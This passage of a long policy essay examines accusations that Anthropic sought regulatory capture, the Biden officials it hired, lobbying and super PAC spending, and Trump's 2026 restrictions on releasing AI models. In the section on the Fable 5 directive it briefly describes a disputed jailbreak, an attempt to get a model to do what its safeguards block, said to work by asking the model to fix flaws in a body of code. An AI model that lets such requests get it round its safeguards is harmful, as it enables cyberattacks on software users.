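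Vice President JD Vance made the argument at an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, saying that when a large established company asks for safety rules, governments should consider whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He had made much the same point at a Senate hearing in July 2024, a few days before Andreessen and Horowitz first described the meetings on their podcast. As a former venture capitalist, Vance could have heard their story privately, but he could also have been suspicious of companies that ask for regulation without having heard it.

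In October 2025, David Sacks singled out one company, Anthropic, as neither Vance's question nor Andreessen's essay had done. Sacks, a venture capitalist who had raised money for Trump, was by then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. He was responding to an essay by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which argued that too many people were pretending AI could not threaten humanity. Axios' *New AI battle* quotes him: "Anthropic is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering."

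The quarrel was partly about state law. The White House had supported a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike from a budget bill. Anthropic had opposed the ban and then endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to publish their safety procedures. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of using California to make law for the whole country. Krishnan had been a partner at a16z until shortly before he joined the administration. Axios asked whether Sacks could fairly accuse anyone of capture when he and others on the AI team came from wealthy parts of the technology industry.

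Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered on October 21 with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and said Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He also said that harming startups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

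The exemption is his better argument. A company trying to crush small rivals would not normally suggest exempting them, and Anthropic was then earning revenue at a rate of $7 billion a year, fourteen times the cutoff. The exemption is a little narrower than he made it sound, because a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must still publish some information about it and report serious safety incidents. But few small companies can afford to train on that scale.

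His point about customers is weaker. Startups that build apps on Anthropic's model, Claude, pay Anthropic, while those that train their own models compete with it. Anthropic could sincerely want thousands of startups as customers and very few as competitors, which is roughly the market Andreessen says the officials described.

Reid Hoffman, a partner at the venture firm Greylock, called Anthropic "one of the good guys" and said Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were also trying to release AI responsibly. His defence is weak evidence because Greylock had invested in Anthropic, as he disclosed. Sacks replied by attacking Hoffman's political donations, and Elon Musk endorsed Sacks in one word. Sacks also denied targeting Anthropic and noted that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use.

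Albergotti (2025), Semafor's technology editor, gave a more detached opinion in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. Drawing on long experience of corporate talk, he judged that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it" and that the two sides really disagreed about the technology. The article also cites a dissenting view from the AI safety commentator Liron Shapira, who accepted that Anthropic's employees are worried but thought the company benefits from presenting safety as a problem it can solve. Both can be right, because Yandle's model allows the same person to believe in a rule and profit from it.

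### The clip returns in 2026

On March 1, 2026, Sacks used the story of the meetings in his dispute with Anthropic. He shared the clip of Andreessen telling Weiss that the government would not allow AI startups to exist, wrote "True", and added that "those Biden AI staffers" had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative campaign group, reported that the post drew nearly 60 million views. That is almost four hundred times as many as a YouTube copy of the July 2024 podcast, although a view of a short post means much less than a view of a long interview.

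Sacks gave no sign of having been at the meetings, so his "True" adds no evidence to Andreessen's account. Two days before the post, Trump had ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company tried to limit what the military could do with it. The post gave readers a reason to see Anthropic as a remnant of the Biden administration during that dispute, and the timing suggests that this was its immediate purpose.

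The fight does not fit well with Andreessen's theory of the bargain, since Anthropic was refusing the government's demands and losing government business. Even if Anthropic had made its bargain with the Democrats, as a defender of the theory could argue, they had been out of power for more than a year by then and had nothing to offer in return.

In May, the Washington Examiner's conservative op-ed *Don’t let government pick winners and losers on AI* (2026) took the charge further. It called Anthropic the chief advocate of "Biden-style AI regulation" and quoted Sacks's line about fear-mongering. It also said Anthropic wanted rules, including export bans on AI chips, to keep out competitors. Those bans are a poor example because they mostly burden chipmakers and Chinese developers, and may leave American startups with more chips to buy.

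The clip circulated again in June 2026, when Eth suggested that the investors had mistaken a forecast for a policy. Critics were also using the story against the people who told it. Techdirt compared it with the Trump administration's own limits on AI releases and concluded that the investors had wanted access and power all along.

### Who moved to Anthropic

Sacks was right that several Biden officials had joined the company. The Daily Beast's *Biden Staffers Find Powerful New Home to Keep Up Fight Against Trump*, a gossipy item from about the middle of 2025, named four of them. In August 2026 the Revolving Door Project's *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials* (2026) counted 14 and named three more:

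| Person | Post under Biden | Work for Anthropic | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elizabeth Kelly | Economic adviser, then head of the AI Safety Institute | Head of beneficial deployments | March 2025 |
| Tarun Chhabra | National Security Council coordinator for technology | Head of national security policy | By mid-2025 |
| Ben Buchanan | White House special adviser on AI | Outside adviser | By mid-2025 |
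| Benjamin Merkel | White House liaison to the Senate | Legislative analyst | By mid-2025 |
| Joel Meyer | Senior posts at Homeland Security | Head of work with civilian agencies | By August 2026 |
| Benjamin Della Rocca, Kristine Lee | National Security Council staff | Not stated | By August 2026 |

No public evidence places any of these seven people at the May 2024 meetings, though some are more likely to have attended than others. Buchanan coordinated AI policy for the White House. Chhabra led work on export controls and investment rules from 2021 to 2025, according to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*. He also served on the staff of Sullivan, one of the three officials Horowitz named. Kelly had moved to the Commerce Department by then, and a liaison to the Senate had little reason to attend. None of the three officials Horowitz named appears among Anthropic's hires. Raimondo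 has the closest connection, through a worker-retraining nonprofit she helps lead that has partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

MRC Free Speech America wrote that Anthropic had hired the officials behind the agenda Andreessen described. Nobody can know that without knowing who those officials were, and Andreessen and Horowitz have not named them. If Andreessen recognised one of Anthropic's hires as the person who told him not to fund startups, naming that person would make the charge far stronger.

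Sacks also left out the former Biden officials at other companies. The Revolving Door Project counted 22 at OpenAI, 9 at Meta and 3 at Palantir. Its *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026) listed 98 across the AI industry as of August 3, about one in seven of them at Anthropic. These figures can't show where most of Biden's AI staff went, because the group searched for people who had joined AI companies and included officials who had never worked on AI. Pirate Wires, a technology publication with little sympathy for Biden's approach, looked up 35 former staffers who had been involved in AI policy. It found that most of the leading ones had gone to universities and think tanks, and only some to the industry.

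Anthropic seems to have leaned towards Democrats in early 2025. The Information reported that Anthropic's hires from the Biden administration annoyed Trump officials working on AI, and that in June the company nearly hired a Republican as its top government lobbyist, then changed its mind and promoted a former Obama aide. Amodei's October statement that Anthropic had hired "Republicans and Democrats alike" was probably accurate, but it didn't mention that episode.

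Anthropic's later choices look like an attempt to correct the impression. It already had a national security advisory council that included Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, as well as Biden-era officials (Intelligence Community News, *Anthropic unveils national security, public sector advisors*). In February 2026 it put Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first White House, on its board (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term*, 2026). In March it told Axios that it was building a bipartisan team in Washington (*Anthropic ramps up D.C. presence*, 2026). It has also paid a lobbying firm with ties to Trump and given $250,000 to an association of Republican attorneys general.

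### The documents on Buchanan's hiring

The best evidence of a link between Anthropic and Biden's AI staff while they were still in government concerns Buchanan. In April 2026 the Washington Examiner reported on documents it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny, the White House adviser who left in June 2022, brought Buchanan in from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded. He used the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets the government borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits.

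The Georgetown centre is linked to Anthropic through Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the money for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021. Moskovitz was also a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in early 2021. Senator Ted Cruz had complained in 2024, in letters that named Moskovitz, that large AI companies were using borrowed staff to advance "their own anti-competitive agenda" from inside the administration.

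That is a real conflict-of-interest question, but several parts of the argument are weak. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so the money came from taxpayers, not the donor. Anthropic was a new company with no product on the market when Matheny arrived. The Washington Examiner connects Anthropic's interests to the restriction on selling advanced chips to China, which did not stop any American from founding an AI company. Anthropic's letter supporting the restriction dates from 2025, after Buchanan had left the government, and doesn't show that the company had brought the restriction about.

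Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. In 2025, Moskovitz moved his Anthropic stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. None of this rules out a subtler influence, since a donor can fund people who already agree with him, and some of them will later hold office. But sharing a donor's outlook is very different from agreeing to protect Anthropic from competition.

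The Revolving Door Project, which is as hostile to Anthropic as Sacks is, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the hires. It argues that AI companies recruit former officials to get "lax regulations" and "lucrative contracts", and to have friends in the next Democratic administration. Two of OpenAI's recruits came from the office that handed out federal money for chip factories, and others came from senior posts at the Defense Department. On this reading, the companies hire former officials for their contacts and their knowledge of how agencies work.

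A list of names doesn't show which of these two theories is right, because a company would hire the same people whether it wanted strict rules or weak ones. The policies the companies ask for after hiring them are better evidence.

### What the capture case gets right

The economic reasoning behind the charge is sound. Many costs of regulation are fixed, so they take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If audits, lawyers and safety staff cost $10 million a year, that would be about 0.14 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its October 2025 rate, but 20 percent for a startup with revenue of $50 million.

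Anthropic has also helped write the rules. Amodei says it proposed part of SB 53, and in October 2026 a federal AI bill it had drafted was circulating in Congress. Sacks objected that the draft treated every model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model and would in time "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He had a good point, because that threshold is a tenth of Biden's, and a training run of that size would have cost about $14 million in 2024, which a well-funded startup can pay. If computation alone decides which companies the law covers, Anthropic's draft would apply to much smaller companies than the California law it supported.

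That month, The Next Web reported that safety advocates had attacked the same draft as too weak. They also worried about regulatory capture, in the form the Revolving Door Project describes, where a company drafts a mild law to prevent a strict one.

The charge of regulatory capture has more support when it comes to open models. In July 2026 Sacks said on his podcast that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition" from them, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026). He was objecting to efforts to label Chinese open models as products of intellectual property theft, which he thought would scare American developers away. He cited Thinking Machines and Cursor, American startups that had built on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Andreessen had predicted in 2023 that large companies would lobby against open source. Anthropic would gain if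 such models became harder to use, though it may also be right about the copying.

In September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest labs had endorsed the idea within nine hours. This looked more like a cartel than anything in Biden's time, since companies that agree to hold back output together usually do so to raise profits. Economists' textbook case of officials helping such companies is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and never approved a new major carrier in forty years. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column by the conservative Erick Erickson in The Alpena News, cited the board as a warning that month. In October, *Why Dario Amodei needs AI regulation for Anthropic to stay on top* (Doescher, 2026) argued that Anthropic needed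 AI to remain an "effective oligopoly" unless its revenue kept growing at the same extraordinary rate.

The airline board could refuse permission, a power that neither Biden's order nor SB 53 created. On November 30, Amodei asked for something closer to that power. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists his proposals: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators inside the labs, government authority to block training or releases, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one. Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He wrote that a big lab with one family of models could absorb these fixed costs, but that they would not work for the many small custom models businesses were making.

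Whether he is right depends on how the law is written. Most small custom models are altered copies of someone else's large model. A law that counted each copy as a frontier model would ruin the small companies that make them, but one that covered only the companies that train the originals would hardly affect those small companies. VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates have a reason to want the copies included, because altered copies may have few safeguards left. So there is a safety argument for the rule that would hurt startups most, and whether that argument is good doesn't depend on the motives of whoever proposes the rule.

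The waiting period is harder to explain as self-interest. It hurts the leading company most, and a rival with a weaker model could use the time to catch up unless it had to wait too. Anthropic had also voluntarily delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, which suggests that its safety concerns were not a pretence.

Some people who are open to regulation are also suspicious of the labs. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) raised the possibility that the companies simply wanted to "block new competitors". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed rules that would slow the race but objected to letting the industry design them, and noted that Amodei's company was winning when it proposed the slowdown. In *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) thought Trump was foolish to say that no regulation was needed,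 but also didn't want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Andreessen and Sacks treat the risk of capture as a reason to have fewer rules, while Karpf and Noah treat it as a reason for someone other than the labs to write them.

### Who has paid to stop regulation

The main problem with the cartel theory is that its supposed members mostly worked against regulation until late 2026. Anthropic was the only major lab to back SB 53. OpenAI belonged to trade groups that lobbied against a California bill on children's use of chatbots, which the governor vetoed. It has also pushed hard for a federal law to override state AI rules. Chris Lehane, who runs its government affairs, calls his version of this "reverse federalism", according to Common Dreams. Companies that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would have had little reason to spend money opposing it.

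The labs' public appeals for regulation since September 2026 are some evidence that they want it. But eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws, only a voluntary accord that the labs had signed at the White House. A company can praise regulation in general and still fight each bill, and OpenAI has a longer record of lobbying against regulation than of asking for it.

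Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI spent $2.22 million, according to the Revolving Door Project, excluding what both paid to outside firms. a16z spent $6.24 million between 2023 and 2025, an average of about $1 million per half-year. On lobbying alone, Anthropic looks richer and more active, as Sacks's argument would suggest.

Campaign donations suggest otherwise. In August 2025 a16z, already a large donor to the crypto super PAC Fairshake, helped start Leading the Future, a super PAC modeled on Fairshake that supports candidates in both parties who are friendly to the AI industry. It began with more than $100 million in commitments, and its other founding backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

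In the story, Brockman's company, OpenAI, was one of the two or three that the government would protect, and a16z was among the victims. a16z also owns a stake in OpenAI, but OpenAI was still an odd political ally if a16z's partners believed it was conspiring with officials to abolish startups.

The committee's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act, a state safety law aimed at the largest developers. Small startups would not have had to comply with it, but OpenAI, Meta and xAI would have, and a16z or its founders have ties to all three. The firm's spending against the law is easier to explain by the interests of its largest investments than by concern for Little Tech, though it may still fear that any law will spread to smaller companies in time, as Midha argued about California's thresholds.

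## What Trump's 2026 limits on AI releases show about the investors' objection

In 2026 Trump, whom Andreessen and Horowitz had backed, restricted the release of AI models more tightly than Biden ever had. Andreessen was by then one of Trump's advisers, and neither investor is known to have protested as they had in 2024. Their near-silence suggests that they cared about who held the power, and which companies it affected, at least as much as about the power itself. This is thin evidence, because people keep quiet for many reasons.

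### From Mythos to the August framework

The change began with Mythos, an Anthropic model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic feared that hackers would misuse it and at first gave it to only about 50 companies. When Anthropic wanted to expand access to 120 companies, the White House objected on security grounds, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products.

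In early May, The New York Times reported that officials were discussing a formal government review of new models before release. At about the same time, Google, Microsoft and xAI said they would give the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation early access to their models. The center was Biden's AI Safety Institute until Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025, when he said innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards".

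Officials then drafted an order under which companies could submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on May 21, but he postponed the signing while executives were already travelling to the ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks, Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called Trump to object. In early June Trump signed an order that described the testing as voluntary and gave officials until August 1 to work out a procedure.

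On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards meant to block its hacking abilities. Three days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The ban applied even inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its customers' citizenship, so it switched both models off for everyone.

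The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the danger. The company understood the technique to be asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 100 independent security experts signed an open letter making a similar argument. Officials thought the jailbreak was serious and had asked Amodei to withdraw the model voluntarily, but he refused.

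*At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relaxed the controls on Mythos on June 26 and lifted those on Fable on June 30, after Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. Fable had been off the market for eighteen days, after being available for three. Also on June 26, OpenAI announced that it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

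The review procedure was ready in early August. The Information reported that the White House had invited staff from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other large companies to go over it. AI companies can choose to submit models to the government before releasing them to partners or the public. According to Techdirt, the White House did not reveal the testing criteria or which models the procedure covers, though the procedure reportedly excludes open models.

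### Biden's order, the alleged plan and Trump's measures

| Measure | Legal force | Models covered | Startups | Open models | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Compulsory reports; no permission needed | Models above a published compute threshold | Almost none large enough to report | No limits; a study | Commerce Department, under a published order |
| Plan alleged in May 2024 | Never specified | The whole field | Shut out | No more free release | Government, through two or three companies |
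| Fable and Mythos directive (June 2026) | Binding export control | Two named models | Lost access as customers | Not covered | Commerce Secretary, by letter |
| GPT-5.6 request (June 2026) | A request | One named model | Most had to wait for access | Not covered | White House |
| Review framework (August 2026) | Voluntary submission | Not published | Cannot tell whether it covers them | Reportedly excluded | White House, on unpublished criteria |

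The June directive was the only confirmed measure that forced a company to take a model off the market. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, called the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advised developers to consider whether they needed to check their users' nationality. The request to OpenAI had no stated legal force, but it came two weeks after the directive, so OpenAI could infer that refusing might lead to a similar order.

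Dean Ball, who wrote Trump's original AI policy, argued when Trump signed the June order that its voluntary testing was really a licensing system. He later complained, in remarks quoted by Techdirt, that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for a licence. He predicted that officials would therefore refuse every request for a general release until somebody wrote a standard. That was too pessimistic, since Fable returned within days. But Anthropic got it back through private negotiation, and another company seeking the same result would have had no published rule to follow.

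Biden's order was much easier for a startup to deal with. Founders could compare their computing plans with a public threshold and see that they had nothing to report, which they can't do with the August framework. Large companies could at least ask questions at the White House, and some critics told reporters that the secrecy would favour those companies. a16z had made a similar complaint in April 2024, when Biden's officials left startups off the Homeland Security board.

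a16z has less to complain of on open models. It had been asking the government to leave them alone since 2023, and the August framework reportedly does. The administration had considered going the other way in July, when it looked at limiting open models in response to Chinese competition. Nvidia organised an industry letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed after a few days of bad publicity, but Anthropic did not, according to Masnick, on Techdirt's *frontier models* page.

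The administration was also divided over who should decide. The Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies each wanted to run the testing, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led much of the response to Mythos. In May Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser, suggested approving models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, publicly rebuked him, saying the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

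Because officials had so much discretion, companies worried about favouritism. In May the government reviewed each expansion of access to Mythos, but did not scrutinise OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same way, though it was almost as capable. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was the largest donor to Trump's super PAC, while Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon. Donations don't fully explain the government's decisions, though, because it asked OpenAI to hold back its next model too.

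Trump's measures were harsher than Biden's published policy but milder than the plan Andreessen describes. None of them limited the number of AI companies or stopped anyone from founding one, and the Fable ban ended in under three weeks. Someone who believes Andreessen's account can therefore still think Trump was the better choice for startups, but that view is harder to defend based only on what the two governments did.

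### How Trump's technology allies divided

Sacks took three positions in about six weeks. He had left his White House job in late March but still had influence with Trump. In May he attended briefings on the draft order and reportedly said he wouldn't oppose it. He then told Trump that voluntary vetting would in practice be a licensing system, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory.

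After the Fable directive in June, Sacks defended the government in a post that Zvi Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude* reproduces. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, and that the administration had acted reluctantly after Amodei refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He said Anthropic could end the matter by fixing the jailbreak, and added that the company had itself promoted the idea that Mythos was a cyberweapon and had asked for regulation.

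When the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, Sacks changed his tone. He recalled that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the AI race by favouring innovation, and wrote, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril" (Axios, *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*).

When Anthropic was ordered to take down a working model over a disputed flaw, with no published standard to appeal to, it was already facing the kind of licensing Sacks had warned Trump about in May. A defender could say that Sacks accepted one quick repair to one product and objected once such interventions seemed likely to become routine. But he may well have minded less because the company was Anthropic, which he had been attacking for months.

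Andreessen's position is harder to establish. In early May, shortly before the plan for reviews became public, he was telling podcast hosts how glad he was that Biden's "ruinous" attacks on AI were over, according to Techdirt's *Trump's AI Oversight Plan Is Everything VCs Claimed To Hate*. After the Fable directive, Ball asked him publicly whether he supported export controls on a model's parameters. The answer disgusted Ball, who wrote that Andreessen had treated Biden's reporting rule as a threat to the whole industry but thought global controls on American models were "based", slang for admirable, when they hit people he disliked.

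That is an opponent's paraphrase, made during a quarrel. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, describes a long satirical post that Andreessen published at about the same time. Half of it mocks regulators as people who would have banned horse-drawn carriages, the other half ironically praises the order, safety and vast compliance industry that regulation would bring, and the post reaches no conclusion. If this was the post that angered Ball, he may have mistaken satire for an endorsement.

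Still, a model's parameters are its weights, so Ball had asked almost the same question that Andreessen and Horowitz say they asked Biden's officials. Andreessen could easily have said that his objection to restricting mathematics also applied to Trump, but he seems to have answered with irony.

Horowitz seems to have said even less. At the end of June, Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, found no public sign that either man regretted supporting Trump.

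Their silence doesn't prove they approved. Andreessen now sits on the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, according to *Beyond P(doom)*, from the think tank CSIS, and so does Sacks. Andreessen's firm, a16z, had even closer access through its chief lobbyist, Collin McCune. In February 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* reported that top White House officials regularly called a16z before any other outsider when they considered a policy that might affect AI companies. People with that kind of access can object privately, and may lose it if they object in public.

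Other investors were more open about their worries. The venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky told Axios that the restrictions were "hugely bearish", meaning that AI companies might lose value if the government could delay their best products. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported clear rules but that it was hard to build with "a moving target". According to *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026), executives at the leading AI companies told Politico that Trump's improvised controls did more damage than anything Biden had proposed.

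The investors were mostly complaining about unpredictability. They could accept government control if they knew what it required, which is quite different from believing that government should leave the technology alone.

Adam Thierer of the libertarian R Street Institute did hold that position in June. He thought Anthropic had spent years inviting controls on frontier models, but he warned fellow critics against enjoying its punishment. He called the directive "truly outrageous" and judged it by what it meant for American AI. In R Street's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*, he objected to a system in which "politically unfavored actors" might have to pull their models on a Friday afternoon. He shared Andreessen's dislike of regulation and of Anthropic's lobbying, yet he readily condemned this use of power.

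Many of Trump's other supporters wanted stronger controls. In May, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other loyalists urged him to test and approve powerful models before release. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, 87 percent of Republican voters wanted the government to be able to block models that threatened national security. So the investors were competing with much of Trump's base for influence, and breaking openly with him might have left supporters of stronger controls in charge of the policy.

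### Masnick's charge, and the best reply to it

In May and June, Masnick argued that the 2026 measures showed the investors had wanted access and power all along. They had said they feared a government that would shut down powerful models, regulate mathematics and choose a few winners. Andreessen had warned of "tyranny far beyond anything even imagined" by twentieth-century dictators. Trump had done much of what they said they feared, and they did not object.

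His best evidence is the July 2024 podcast, in which the two men talked at length about which officials would not meet them and spoke warmly of dinner with Trump. He also cites an interview with Jason Calacanis, an investor who hosts a podcast with Sacks. When asked why technology investors had been so angry with Biden, Calacanis replied, "Because Biden didn't return their calls." He said business people would rather have a president they can reach and bargain with, even if they have to give something in return, than one who ignores them.

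Calacanis was describing a class of people, and he has no special knowledge of what Andreessen and Horowitz were thinking. His explanation fits their complaints about being snubbed. But they could have wanted access and also cared about policy, since people usually seek out officials to influence their decisions. The podcast also included long and specific arguments about taxes and AI rules, which would have been unnecessary if the two men had cared only about access.

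The best reply to Masnick is something Horowitz said on that podcast. "When things start happening that do need regulation, then we should regulate them," he said, just before he compared Biden's approach to outlawing cars for fear of one too fast to control. In 2024 no public model could do much for a skilled hacker. By 2026 Anthropic was limiting Mythos because it feared attacks on critical infrastructure, and the National Security Agency found the same model useful. Because the danger had since become real, Horowitz could have opposed controls in 2024 and accepted them in 2026 without contradicting himself.

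This is a good defence of the limits on Mythos, but a weaker one of the Fable directive, where the issue was whether one jailbreak gave people anything they couldn't already get from other models. If Anthropic and the outside experts were right that it didn't, the government removed a product used by startups across the country and prevented very little harm. The case for delaying GPT-5.6 is also uncertain, because Axios reported that Chinese systems had already matched the best American models at hacking in two security evaluations. A delay would therefore have kept the ability from fewer people than officials may have hoped.

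Under Horowitz's principle, the government also needs a way to know when things have started happening. Executive Order 14110 required companies to report on dangers including automated hacking, and let them go ahead once they had reported. That seems a mild way of waiting for real problems, but a16z opposed it. The order's repeal may not have mattered much in this case, because Anthropic voluntarily gave the government access to Mythos. Another company might not have done so. Meta, whose board includes Andreessen, reportedly angered officials in 2026 by refusing to let them examine its models before release.

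The reply also does not answer the argument about mathematics. Andreessen and Horowitz had said that regulation was premature, but also that governments should regulate what people do with AI and never the models themselves. Someone might reasonably give up that rule because of a dangerous model in 2026. But neither man is known to have said he changed his mind, and in February 2026, a few months before the Fable directive, Horowitz was still presenting the official's willingness to restrict models as shocking.

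Financial interest explains some of the investors' behaviour but not all of it. The Fable ban hurt Anthropic, and because a16z has a stake in Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, the firm had little financial reason to protest. The delay to GPT-5.6 hurt OpenAI, yet the investors seem to have protested that no more loudly. However, the administration spared open models, on which much of the firm's portfolio depends. If a16z had to choose where to use its influence, it would probably have chosen to protect those models.

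Andreessen and Horowitz seem to have feared permanent control by an administration they distrusted, but to have been able to tolerate temporary and rather arbitrary control by one that listened to them. Thierer, who opposed government control as such, spoke up at once. The investors' attitude is less high-minded than their case in 2024, but it is common in business and not irrational. They would look considerably better if either man said he had fought the directive in private.

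### Why this cannot settle what officials said in May 2024

Even if Masnick is entirely right about the investors' motives, an official could still have told them that the government would allow only two or three AI companies, because a selfish witness can report a remark accurately. If both men had denounced Trump in June 2026, they would have been more consistent, but their memories would be no more reliable. However, they were quicker to condemn an unfriendly government for what it might do than to criticise a friendly one for what it had done. This gives some reason to suspect that in 2024 they put the worst interpretation on what they heard.

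The Fable directive is more relevant to what a government can do. Officials used export law and a letter to take a frontier model off the market in one evening, because a ban on foreign users became a ban on everyone. When asked whether the executive had the authority, Ball answered "yeah probably", though he thought a challenge might raise free speech questions. Anthropic complied and then negotiated, so the episode ended without a court ruling.

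An official who boasted in 2024 of the government's power over AI would therefore have been closer to the truth about commercial models than about linear algebra. To limit AI to two or three companies, the government would have had to use that power against each new competitor and give a security reason each time. Biden's officials had the same export law, but the only rule on model weights they wrote under it, in January 2025, left companies free to sell their models in the United States.
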